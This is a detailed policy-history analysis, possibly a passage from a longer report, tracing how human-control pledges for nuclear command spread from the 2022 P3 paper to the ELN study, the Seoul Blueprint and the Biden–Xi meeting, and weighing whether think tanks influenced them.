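*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, is dated 29 July, three days before the Review Conference opened in New York. It lists nine elements of risk reduction that the three states thought the conference could endorse. In the seventh, paragraph 5(vii), they promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

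Most of the other eight elements describe things the three governments said they already did. They did not target their weapons at any state's territory, they published information on their nuclear doctrine, and they kept their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents. The paper does not mention AI. A delegate who knew nothing of the debate about AI could have read paragraph 5(vii) as an assurance about sound procedures, like the paragraph before it on preventing accidents.

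The P3 wrote the paper five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and condemned Russia's "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric" in its first paragraph. Their ministers made the same complaint on 1 August in the *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022) and presented the paper as a way to carry forward the January statement, but did not mention human control. The wish to look responsible next to Russia is enough to explain why the three governments published a list of good practices, but not why the list included human control.

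The pledge begins with the phrase "Consistent with long-standing policy", which the P3 did not use for any of the other eight elements. The older rules settled who makes the decision but not how far software could inform it, so the phrase fits only part of the pledge. A new commitment can also be consistent with an old policy without being part of it. The P3 cited no earlier document that would show whether they meant the pledge was new or already part of that policy.

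The conference ended on 26 August without a final document because Russia objected to a reference to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. It never endorsed the list, so paragraph 5(vii) remained a promise by three governments.

### The American review of October

The Nuclear Posture Review is the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, and recent presidents have each ordered one early in their terms. The public version came out on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The text was largely complete much earlier. Kimball's *Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2022) reported that the White House sent Congress a classified defence strategy on 28 March, with the review as an annex. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration’s Nuclear Posture Review* gives Russia's invasion of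 Ukraine as the likely cause of the delay in publication.

The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) includes the pledge in a passage on unintended escalation, meaning escalation that follows from an accidental or unauthorised launch. The department lists several safeguards: American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, redundant sensors give high confidence of detecting an attack, and the United States does not rely on launching its missiles while an attack is under way. It then promises that a human will stay "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The passage does not mention AI either.

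The four texts compare as follows.

| Text | Form of human control | What it covers | Is the promise linked to AI? | Does it ask other states to follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 statement, January | None | Nothing | No | No |
| British strategy, June | "Human political control" | The weapons, "at all times" | Yes | Yes, all nuclear states |
| P3 paper, July | "Human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No | Not directly, but offered for the conference to endorse |
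| US review, October | A human "in the loop" | The same actions, for presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use | No | No |

The promises became broader between June and July but no longer mentioned AI. The October text is the strictest if "in the loop" has the Pentagon's usual meaning, because a system would then need a person's authorisation at every critical step, including those that inform the president. Early-warning satellites and radars detect launches automatically, so the promise probably applies to judgments about their data and not to the detection itself. The department did not say where it drew that line. "Control and involvement" is looser, since an analyst who reads a computer's assessment and passes it on is involved, but whether that analyst is in control is debatable.

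### Where the P3's words came from

The P3 paper pairs "informing" with "executing", which neither institute had done, and the American review repeats the pairing. Other phrases in the P3 paper appear in American and British government texts of that year.

| P3 paper, July 2022 | Where else it appears |
|---|---|
| "special charge to be responsible custodians" | US review, in the same words |
| "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" | US review, in the same words |
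| "all actions critical to informing and executing" | US review, in the same words |
| "reduce the risk of nuclear conflict and enhance mutual trust and security" | British strategy, in the same words |
| Dialogue to reduce the risk of "misinterpretation and miscalculation" | British strategy, which adds "error" |

These matches are much stronger evidence than a shared use of "human control", because three phrases as long and specific as those in the first three rows are unlikely to appear in two documents by chance. The P3 paper either drew on the American review or supplied wording for it, and it also used language that British officials were using in June.

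The direction of borrowing is less certain for the American phrases than for the British ones. The British strategy came out six weeks before the P3 paper, while the public American review came out three months after it. Congress had received the classified review in March, four months before the P3 paper, so the wording may already have existed then. The Pentagon could also have revised the public version after August to match what the three governments had agreed. Where the American review refers to "the President", the P3 paper has "leaders" in one place and "sovereign decisions" in another. This is only weak evidence by itself for an American origin, because although drafters adapting an American text for three countries would have had to make those changes, Americans adapting a joint text for their own review would have made them in reverse.

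In either case, officials drafted the sentence. One of them could still have taken the idea from a research report and put it into government language, and comparing phrases would not reveal this.

### The Stockholm Initiative and SIPRI

In their paper's section on disarmament and arms control, the P3 wrote that they had noted "with interest" the proposals of three groups of governments: the Stockholm Initiative on Nuclear Disarmament, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND). In the section that contains the pledge, they wrote only that "existing initiatives" were making welcome contributions to risk reduction. They did not name a research institute in either section.

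The Stockholm Initiative is the most obvious route by which SIPRI might have influenced the P3, because Sweden leads the initiative and funds SIPRI. Ministers from 16 countries without nuclear weapons launched it in June 2019, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament*. In Berlin in February 2020 they adopted 22 proposals, called "stepping stones", on matters such as accidental nuclear use and the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine.

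The Stockholm Initiative first submitted its main paper on nuclear risk, *A Nuclear Risk Reduction Package* (2021), in May 2021 with the support of 20 countries. Its revised version, *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), followed on 12 August 2022 with 31 supporters, two weeks after the date of the P3 paper. The revised version mentions AI twice. The initiative wanted the P5 to discuss ways to stop new technologies, including AI and machine learning, from creating or worsening nuclear risks, and it wanted more research on the subject. It did not ask any state, in either version, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. It devoted a separate paper to emerging technologies only in 2025.

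The P3 could therefore have learned from the initiative that other governments were worried about AI, but not that those governments wanted the promise they received. Neither the revised risk paper nor the Swedish government's history of the initiative mentions SIPRI. According to *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads* (Paul and Ingram 2023), the Swiss foreign ministry led the work on the risk paper. A SIPRI working paper with ten practical steps to revitalise the NPT drew attention to risks from emerging technologies, which shows that SIPRI and the initiative had a common interest. Swedish officials could easily have consulted SIPRI without recording it, but a consultation would explain little about a pledge that the initiative had not requested.

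BASIC's connection with the initiative is better documented than SIPRI's. In *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (2021), BASIC states that its method "underpins" the group. However, Sweden's *Unlocking disarmament diplomacy through a “stepping stone” approach* (2019) is dated 25 April, and BASIC's *Stepping Stones to Disarmament* (2019), which uses the same unusual term, appeared in May. The documents do not show whether BASIC gave Sweden the idea in private before either text came out or developed an idea that Swedish diplomats already had.

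### Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament

The United States started CEND under President Trump's first administration. CEND brings together states with and without nuclear weapons to discuss what would have to change before disarmament became possible, and does much of its work in subgroups. The third subgroup dealt with interim measures to reduce nuclear risks, so a proposal for human control would have belonged there.

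Ambassadors Michael Biontino and Jarmo Viinanen chaired the subgroup. Wilfred Wan, who was not from the ELN, was the non-government expert who assisted them and helped prepare its conclusions. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2020) gives his post at that time as lead researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva. He later moved to SIPRI, where he became head of its programme on weapons of mass destruction. He is the closest personal link between SIPRI and any of the three groups that the P3 named.

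The link does not extend to the pledge, however. CEND's *Interim Measures to Reduce the Risks Associated with Nuclear Weapons*, the subgroup's conclusions, came after the Review Conference and cites the P3 paper among the texts submitted to it. The chairs and Wan described a type of measure that a government could announce alone, without verification or waiting for others to do the same. A human-control pledge is such a measure, but it is not among the dozens of examples in the main text. The nearest example is transparency about command structures, and the text does not mention AI.

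The ELN may have helped another CEND subgroup, but this one dealt with risk reduction. The network did later regard these groups as useful places to promote its ideas. Its *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (2024), which the German foreign ministry funded, names both CEND and the Stockholm Initiative as relevant forums, but it appeared two years after the P3 made their promise.

### Meetings that officials attended

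Two other think tanks had more direct access to the governments concerned. One was the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Since 2009 it has worked with the Royal United Services Institute in London and the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique in Paris to organise an annual dialogue on nuclear policy among British, French and American experts. According to CSIS's *European Trilateral Track 2 Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), most of the experts are former senior officials, and serving senior officials from all three governments have routinely taken part. The dialogue is therefore closer to track 1.5 than to track 2, despite its name.

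The dialogue drew its members from the same three countries that wrote the P3 paper. If those governments wanted to test a joint sentence on nuclear weapons with friendly outsiders, this would have been a natural place to do it. But the consensus statement for 2022 does not mention AI or human control, although its signatories discussed the Nuclear Posture Review, the failed Review Conference and the need for the P3 to avoid contradicting one another in public. The statement refers to events of early 2023, so its signatories wrote it after the P3 paper, and it cannot show what the participants had discussed beforehand.

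The American National Nuclear Security Administration paid for both the Livermore study that the ELN published in February 2022 and the CSIS statement. An idea in either document might have started with American officials.

BASIC had access to the British government in particular. With the University of Birmingham, it runs the Programme on Nuclear Responsibilities, which encourages states to discuss nuclear weapons in terms of what they owe to their own people, their allies and their adversaries. The October 2021 meeting was part of this programme, and its 14 participants included civil servants from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry of Defence published the AI strategy eight months later. The organisers tried to split each discussion group evenly between government and civil society.

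Cervasio records that participants saw a robust command-and-control system as one of the ways Britain already protected its people. They also thought the government should plan further ahead for emerging technologies, for instance by commissioning reports and sharing expertise with think tanks. She records no proposal for a pledge of human control. The P3 put "responsible practices" in the title of their paper, which slightly resembles the programme's vocabulary, but "responsible" is a common word in diplomacy and the ministry was already using it for its own AI policy. Cervasio's report also cites a 2020 paper on the P5 process that the ELN had produced with King's College London, so the organisers knew of the network's work. That paper was about how the five powers could use the Review Conference, not about AI.

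BASIC's *Strategic Risk Reduction in the European Context* is an annex to a Dutch parliamentary document, so the paper did reach the Dutch parliament. No comparable evidence connects a SIPRI or ELN report to the three pledges of 2022.

### The case for influence and the case against

The P3 paper passes the timing test, because SIPRI and the ELN had published their main work on the subject by the middle of 2021. The other tests show little evidence of influence. The paper's distinctive wording matches government texts, the groups it names had not asked for human control, and the governments did not credit any institute. The P3 wrote that they supported "inclusive dialogues" between officials and civil society, but this is a general courtesy.

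The case for influence begins with the British strategy, the only one of the three pledges that mentions AI. The pledge appears in a discussion of AI and strategic stability, the subject of SIPRI's 2020 report, and the ministry considered benefits as well as dangers, as SIPRI's researchers had. SIPRI had listed a commitment to human control of the launch decision among its options, and had suggested that one state could take such a step alone and quickly, as Britain then did. Participants at the BASIC meeting had told officials to make more use of think tanks on emerging technologies. On this account, the institutes helped British officials see the problem, Britain made a promise and asked others to join it, and the two other governments did so six weeks later in words that mostly came from Washington. Nothing in the four texts contradicts this account. Officials have not mentioned the institutes'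 help, but such silence would be normal.

The argument's weakness is that each step needs separate proof. Suppose, generously, that there was an even chance that the institutes' research led to the British sentence, and an even chance that the P3 would have left human control out of their paper without it. The chance that the research affected the P3 pledge by this route would then be one in four. These figures are invented, but as long as neither step is certain, the whole chain is less likely than either step alone.

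The case against influence has fewer steps. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the next Nuclear Posture Review affirm human control, and the review did so. The commission also urged Washington to seek similar statements from other states. American officials had a text by March 2022, and at a conference that August they and two allies needed to show that they were acting responsibly. Adding a sentence on human control would have required no concession, since none of the three believed that it changed its policy. This account explains the American pledge, the timing of the joint one and much of its wording without SIPRI or the ELN. It explains the British strategy less well, since that document came out before either American text was public and used different words. But the British ministry could have read the commission's report as easily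 as SIPRI's.

Parallel advocacy is therefore the better explanation of the P3 pledge and the American review. The origin of the British sentence is less certain, because nothing explains it as well as the commission's recommendation explains the American one. Testimony from the officials who drafted the British sentence would do most to settle the question, but neither the strategy's nuclear section nor the P3 paper identifies its drafters.

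The classified review of March 2022 could also narrow the possibilities considerably. If it already contained the sentence on "informing and executing", American officials had written the core of the P3 pledge before Britain published its strategy, and the British route would lose most of its importance. If it did not, the three governments probably worked out the sentence between April and July, and a suggestion from London, with any research behind it, could have made a difference.

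## The ELN study of 2023 and the effort to widen the pledge

The ELN published its main study of AI and nuclear weapons on 13 November 2023, more than fifteen months after the P3's joint pledge. The study therefore came too late to influence that pledge or the British and American pledges of 2022. The project's earlier, unpublished work also came too late, because its workshops started from reviews of official policy that already included the British strategy of June 2022.

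The study could still have influenced what came next, because at the end of 2022 China and Russia had not made a human-control pledge and the P5 had no joint one. Over the next two years, the ELN and the US government, which had paid for the study, both argued that the P5 should make a joint commitment.

### The project and its authors

Alice Saltini, then the network's research coordinator, ran the project and wrote its final report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023). She set out to compare how the P5 saw the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear forces, and to propose ways of reducing the risks. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance funded the project.

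Because most published research concerned the United States, the ELN commissioned reviews of what officials and experts in the other four countries had written. SIPRI staff wrote the Chinese review, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), which translated and annotated Chinese military and academic writing. Fei Su had co-written SIPRI's June 2020 report, which Saltini also cited. By 2023, the two institutes were no longer separate sources of advice on this subject.

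Héloïse Fayet of Ifri, a French institute of international relations, wrote the French review. She had earlier worked as an analyst at the French armed forces ministry. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the Russian review. He had previously worked at think tanks in Moscow and at the Russian Diplomatic Academy, according to the European Leadership Network's *Oleg Shakirov*. Saltini wrote the British review and covered the United States from public documents.

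The authors presented their findings at a first workshop. A second brought together experts from all five countries, including analysts, scholars, people from private companies and "defence practitioners". That term, like "practitioners" at SIPRI's workshops, could cover serving or retired officials. Saltini called the discussions confidential and did not name the participants.

### What the reviews found about human control

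Saltini concluded that all five states stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions and agreed with the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but she could not tell how similarly they understood it. Her evidence for the agreement is uneven, as the country findings show.

| Country | What officials had said | What experts had written |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for critical nuclear decisions | AI could speed up warning and help leaders process information |
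| United Kingdom | "Human political control" at all times | Full automation is too risky, but AI could act as an adviser |
| France | Humans will always have a role in nuclear decisions; nothing on AI in NC3 | Very little on the subject |
| China | Humans must control weapon systems; nothing specific to nuclear weapons | AI should support commanders, and humans should make the final decision |
| Russia | No formal document on military AI | Humans should have the central role, but how much to automate is disputed |

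The evidence that China and Russia agree comes mainly from unofficial writing. Saltini noted that China had not made clear whether it accepted humans in the loop for critical nuclear decisions, which is hard to reconcile with her summary that all five states did. The informal consensus she described among Chinese policy experts, academics and some military officers is useful evidence of what Beijing might accept, but the government could still decline to make the pledge.

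China had already moved some way towards a pledge in its general statements. Su and Yuan pointed to two Chinese position papers, one from 2021 on military AI and one from 2022 on the ethics of AI, which both said that humans should always control the technology. A Chinese working paper of July 2022 on autonomous weapons took the same position. A later Chinese statement about nuclear weapons would therefore have applied an existing position to a new case. Su and Yuan thought China was unlikely to go further and propose rules restricting military AI, given how quickly it was putting AI into its armed forces.

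Saltini found Russia's approach even less transparent than China's, and wrote that the nature and extent of human control in Russian systems were still debated. The Russian literature discussed using AI to help plan retaliation, and possibly to pass on launch orders semi-automatically. Such an arrangement could satisfy a promise that a human will make the decision, but might break the P3 wording, which also covers the actions that execute it. Russia may therefore have had a reason to avoid the P3 text even if its leaders intended to keep the decision for themselves.

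Shakirov made eight recommendations in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), but did not propose a pledge. The first was a glossary of AI terms, because the lack of a common vocabulary complicated discussion even within a single country. He also suggested "fear-mapping", in which states would list the ways they think AI could cause a nuclear war and then work out how to prevent each one. A joint promise about a "human in the loop" would mean little if the five governments understood the phrase differently, so he wanted states to settle the terms and the dangers before signing a pledge.

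The French review, Fayet's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), found that no official French document dealt directly with AI in nuclear command. Fayet reported that most French officials working on deterrence considered AI a "non-subject", partly because they thought that raising it would compromise the purity of deterrence. In her summary, the French thought AI in nuclear command was either too dangerous to mention or too unlikely to need mentioning. Yet France had joined the P3 pledge in 2022. A government with this attitude could easily sign a sentence on human control in a paper that never mentioned AI, but research on AI and nuclear risk is much less likely to have persuaded it to do so. This strengthens the case that the sentence had another source.

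### Why a promise might not be enough

Saltini distinguished older AI, which followed fixed rules, from modern systems based on deep learning. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used the older kind to automate parts of early warning, launch logistics and missile targeting. Those systems gave false alarms, and both countries concluded that people had to check the data. Deep learning systems learn patterns from large amounts of data by adjusting a vast number of internal values, and even their designers often cannot explain why a system produced a particular answer. Large language models, which generate text, can also produce false statements that sound certain.

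These properties weaken a human-control pledge. A duty officer can check a radar warning against a satellite picture, but has no similar way to check the reasoning of a system that combines hundreds of signals into one assessment. Saltini wrote that real human control might become unrealistic if a system had more information than its operators or worked too fast for them to step in. She also thought AI could help by processing warnings faster and giving leaders more time, so her argument was about which systems to exclude from which tasks.

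The second workshop gave some support to this concern. Participants played through two simulated crises in which they believed that an opponent had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many of them preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and analysis. They tended to trust a machine's advice when it matched what they already believed, so a leader inclined to escalate would find a recommendation to escalate more convincing. A human would still make the decision in such a case, and no existing pledge about it would be broken. Saltini also observed that younger participants were more willing to trust the machine. She gave no numbers for these patterns, and simulations with experts are a weak guide to how presidents behave, so the findings are best read as warnings about what could go wrong.

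### The study's advice

Saltini proposed a way of rating the risk of each use of AI in NC3. Half of the rating concerns the technology: how well people can understand it, how many tasks it can perform and how well, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. The other half concerns where a state installs it and how much it does without supervision. She sorted the uses into four levels of impact, which the last column of the table applies to the narrowest kind of pledge.

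| Impact | Saltini's examples | Would a promise that a human decides on nuclear use restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring equipment, choosing communication routes, training | No |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics | No |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets | No, provided a leader makes the decision |
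| Very high | Autonomous retaliation | Yes |

The software in the earlier example of the six-minute decision belongs in the third row.

Saltini's central proposal was a moratorium on the most dangerous combinations. The P5 should agree not to put the most advanced deep-learning models, and large language models in particular, into the parts of NC3 where a failure would do most harm. She did not assign scores to the levels, so the rating could not yet show which combinations the moratorium would cover. She also gave two different conditions for ending it. In the report, it would last until the models were entirely interpretable and their technical risks solved, which could be forever, since she noted that research on interpreting deep-learning models had made little progress. In the online summary, it would last until states had developed and agreed a risk framework, which could take a few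 years of diplomacy.

Saltini put the human-control pledge second, as the measure for lower-risk models. She wanted the P5 to hold a common position on human control and suggested that they jointly promise never to decide on a nuclear launch without a human in the loop. She wrote that this promise could build on the P5 statement of January 2022. In the British review, the European Leadership Network similarly suggested that the five states could collectively pledge to preserve human involvement in critical decision-making about nuclear weapons.

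This was the first time the ELN had plainly asked the P5 for a joint promise, but the main report's wording was narrower than the promise that three of the five had already made. The P3's promise covered the actions that inform and execute a decision, while Saltini's suggested text covered only the decision to launch. A narrower text would have been easier for Russia and China to accept, although she did not give this as her reason.

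No pledge that governments have made since includes any part of the moratorium. If a government had adopted even part of it, such as a named class of models or a ban on machine-generated options for leaders, that would have been strong evidence of the ELN's influence, because few others were proposing it in that form.

### Washington's own campaign

The bureau that funded the ELN's project was already pursuing the same goal through diplomacy. In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, it issued the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding practices that the department invited other governments to endorse. One clause repeated the P3 promise almost word for word, calling on states to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on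 nuclear use.

The final version, which the State Department issued in November 2023 with the backing of a first group of other governments, omitted the clause on nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that nearly all the countries the department hoped to sign up had no nuclear weapons, so the clause would have placed no obligation on them and could have caused disagreement. The American effort to spread the P3 wording through a broad declaration stopped in the same month that the ELN recommended a commitment by the P5 alone.

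American officials had already been looking to the P5. In a June 2023 speech to the Arms Control Association in Washington, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said one step the five powers could take together was keeping a human in the loop for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in the same State Department bureau, by then renamed, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had made clear commitments to human control, and that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. According to Reuters, he added that such a statement would be very welcome among the P5.

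The ELN study probably did not give American officials the idea of a joint P5 commitment to human control, because Sullivan had proposed one five months before the study appeared. The study did recommend the commitment to a government bureau, and Dean, an official from that bureau, publicly called for one six months later, which on its own would suggest influence. The ELN could have discussed the idea with officials before publishing it, but they had little need for the suggestion. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had urged Washington in 2021 to seek matching statements from Russia and China.

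### Informing the bureau or carrying its message

Given the order of events, the bureau may have funded the study either to get information it lacked or to have an independent European organization tell the other nuclear powers what Washington was already telling them. Some evidence supports each explanation.

An arms control bureau would want reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing before asking those governments for a common statement. The workshops also let experts from all five countries react to ideas without committing anyone. An American official who read Su and Yuan would have learned that Beijing already accepted human control of weapons in general terms and that Chinese experts saw AI in a supporting role. The Russian material would have shown that a promise about carrying out orders might be harder to obtain than one about the decision to use nuclear weapons. This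 would be conceptual influence, or influence on tactics.

The recommendation for a joint P5 pledge, by contrast, matched what the funder already wanted. The ELN had not made it in 2021, when German money paid for its main workshop, and did so only after the United States had made its own pledge and begun to seek others. This sequence would result if governments had influenced the ELN, but an independent researcher might also have noticed that three of the five states had made a pledge and seen the other two as the obvious next step.

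The proposed moratorium on the most capable models is the best evidence that the bureau did not write the study's conclusions. Saltini's survey of American policy found that officials were interested in using advanced technology for decision support in NC3 and willing to automate some functions further. A moratorium would therefore have constrained the American programme as well as the others, and a government using the study only to promote its own position would have had little reason to fund that recommendation.

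The study probably gave American officials a better picture of the other four states and some outside support for a proposal they already had. It could have widened the pledge only if someone in Beijing or Moscow, or an American negotiating with them, acted on it.

### The audiences in Vienna and at the NPT

On 21 March 2024 the ELN presented its findings at a public panel with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research institute in a city where many governments keep diplomatic missions for nuclear affairs. According to the VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), Saltini, Su, Fayet and Shakirov presented the findings for the four countries. All four speakers agreed that the P5 regarded fully automated nuclear weapon systems as inconceivable, and that the meaning of "human-in-the-loop" varied from state to state.

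Su wanted the P5 to hold a serious dialogue on specific uses of AI in NC3, since states had no benchmarks for judging which uses were acceptable and which an opponent might see as escalation. Fayet wanted France to support a P5 initiative, and said that French experts and officials held very different views on the subject. The VCDNP's account does not identify any officials in the audience or any response from a government. The event was public, so diplomats could easily have heard the argument, but that does not show that any of them reported it home.

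The link to the NPT is even weaker. The ELN's biography of Saltini, printed in the November 2023 report, says that several multilateral forums "such as the NPT" had given her ideas a platform, but it names no meeting or delegation. Her advice did suit that audience, since she wanted the P5 to describe their plans for managing AI risks in the national reports they submit to NPT meetings, and all the treaty's members to hold sessions on AI with companies and academics. She also drew on a paragraph on emerging technology in the draft final document that the 2022 Review Conference had failed to adopt. Three of the P5 later mentioned human control in their national reports for 2026, but submitting those reports was already established practice, and restating a position on human control is much less than publishing the plans she wanted.

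On its web page for the study, the ELN gives the findings, the funder and the main recommendations, but does not claim that any government changed its position as a result.

### The House of Lords committee

An episode in Britain is a better test, because Parliament recorded both the advice and the government's answer. In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. The European Leadership Network noted in its British review that the committee discussed NC3 in at least one session that June and invited experts on the subject.

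The committee had a direct connection to the ELN through one of its members, Lord Browne of Ladyton, the network's chair. The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists him among those present on 29 June. The three witnesses that day were a software engineer, a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a professor from the University of Southampton. In total, the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The witness list for 29 June does not show whether anyone from SIPRI or the ELN's staff gave evidence on another day.

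The committee published its report on 1 December 2023, eighteen days after Saltini's. On nuclear weapons it went further than either institute. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* lists as a main recommendation that Britain lead efforts to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Saltini had proposed suspending certain models in certain functions, and SIPRI's researchers in 2020 had thought states might agree to rule out full automation. A total prohibition would also cover uses that both considered potentially helpful, such as analysing sensor data. If Lord Browne had been passing on the ELN's advice, the committee would more likely have asked for something like the moratorium. He may have encouraged his colleagues to take up the subject, but the text they agreed on does not resemble the ELN's.

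The UK government neither accepted nor openly rejected the prohibition in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, published in February 2024. It repeated its June 2022 promise almost word for word and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar one. It did not use the broader P3 wording, although the committee had asked about the whole of NC3 and not only the decision. The government also reused the line about nuclear conflict and mutual trust from the 2022 strategy and the P3 paper.

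When the Lords debated the exchange on 19 April 2024, the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, complained that ministers would not commit to removing AI from nuclear command entirely. He credited them with accepting human control in NC3 as a whole, though they had not gone that far in writing. He argued that AI would shorten the time for decisions and that an attacker could corrupt the data on which a system had learned, and that the results could be catastrophic (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). Lord Browne, who spoke soon afterwards, said that time was short and dealt only with the government's refusal to define autonomous weapons. He did not mention nuclear weapons or the ELN's study.

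In this case the ELN had a channel to a British policy process, and its advice came in time to influence the government's reply. The advice carried more authority than a think tank report because it came through a committee, which the government answers in writing. But the wording of the British pledge did not change. That rules out influence on the 2024 restatement unless the government would otherwise have weakened or dropped its promise, and nothing suggests that it was considering either.

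The government's reply does offer a lead on where the British sentence of 2022 came from. In it, the government revealed that the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, made up of experts from defence, universities, industry and civil society, had advised on the Defence AI Strategy while the ministry was developing it. The ministry committed to publishing the panel's membership and the minutes of its six meetings. If an outside expert did suggest the promise on nuclear weapons, those minutes are more likely to record the suggestion than anything the ELN or SIPRI published in 2023.

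## The Seoul summit and the Biden–Xi affirmation of 2024

By the middle of 2024, the United States had spent more than a year trying to get other governments, above all China, to join the promise it had made with Britain and France. In September, more than 60 countries endorsed the P3 wording at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a shorter sentence in Lima. The source of the Seoul text is easy to trace, but the Lima sentence is harder because it came out of private talks that only American officials have described in any detail.

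### The nuclear sentence in the Seoul Blueprint

South Korea held the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. According to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), nearly 100 countries took part, including the United States, China and Ukraine, and officials adopted the non-binding Blueprint for Action on the second day. Most of the Blueprint's 20 numbered points concern military AI in general, but the fifth concerns weapons of mass destruction and ends with a sentence on nuclear decisions (REAIM, 2024).

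| Part of the sentence | P3 paper, July 2022 | Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Consistent with long-standing policy", followed by a promise | "it is especially crucial to" |
| Kind of control | "maintain human control and involvement" | The same words |
| Actions covered | "for all actions critical to informing and executing" | The same words |
| Decisions covered | "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | The same words |
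| Ending | Nothing further | "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" |

The three middle rows form a run of 19 identical words, so the drafters in Seoul must have copied the P3 sentence or a text that repeated it. They even kept "sovereign decisions", an odd phrase for a document that countries without nuclear weapons were meant to endorse. Their new opening turned a promise by three governments about their own weapons into a general principle that any state could support. The new ending probably reassured countries that favour disarmament, which might otherwise have seemed to accept nuclear weapons by endorsing a rule for their use.

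The sentence is also stricter than the rest of the Blueprint, which calls only for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI generally. Officials writing a nuclear rule from scratch would probably have chosen wording closer to the rest of the document.

American officials had already tried to spread the sentence by including it in the draft declaration of February 2023, but later removed it. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained why at the United Nations on 13 November 2023. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes her as saying that many governments had welcomed the statement, but that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Her department did not want the sentence to become a "stumbling block" for states considering the declaration.

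It was less of an obstacle in Seoul. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), reports that more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint with the sentence, while 58 had endorsed the American declaration without it by November 2024. South Korean officials told Reuters that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as earlier texts such as that declaration. The sentence therefore most likely reached Seoul from the P3 paper through American officials, or through Britain, which co-wrote the paper and co-hosted the summit. The Blueprint does not record who proposed the sentence.

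The ELN published its study of AI and nuclear command on the same day that Jenkins spoke. The findings were presented in Vienna four months later, so the network did contribute to the discussion she had asked for. It may have made some delegations more comfortable with the subject before Seoul. That would be a conceptual influence, but the Blueprint cannot confirm it. The Blueprint does not mention the moratorium that the network had proposed.

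### Who endorsed it, and SIPRI's part

Su and colleagues counted France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States as the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Blueprint. China, India, Israel, North Korea and Russia did not endorse it. China's absence from the list stood out because its officials had attended the summit. Pakistan was the only new nuclear-armed supporter, since the other three had written the sentence.

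SIPRI has little connection to the text. The governments in Seoul noted the establishment of the REAIM Global Commission, an expert body attached to the summits, but did not name its members or any research institute, so the Blueprint does not show whether SIPRI staff advised the commission. Even if they did, their work could not explain the nuclear sentence, because the P3 had published the words in 2022, before the REAIM process began in 2023.

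SIPRI's researchers treated the sentence as the work of governments. Su and colleagues reviewed the Blueprint six months later with funding from the German foreign ministry. They wrote that its nuclear language "replicates" the P3 paper and did not mention any contribution by SIPRI. One of them, Wilfred Wan, had direct experience of this kind of diplomacy, having earlier advised the CEND subgroup on nuclear risk.

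### What the presidents affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit, for the last time before Biden left office. The two governments published slightly different accounts of the meeting.

The American account of the meeting is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The fullest Chinese account is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) is a shorter English report, and Han and Yang covered the meeting in Chinese for Xinhua, the state news agency.

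| Account | Wording on nuclear weapons | Adds a line on caution in military AI? |
|---|---|---|
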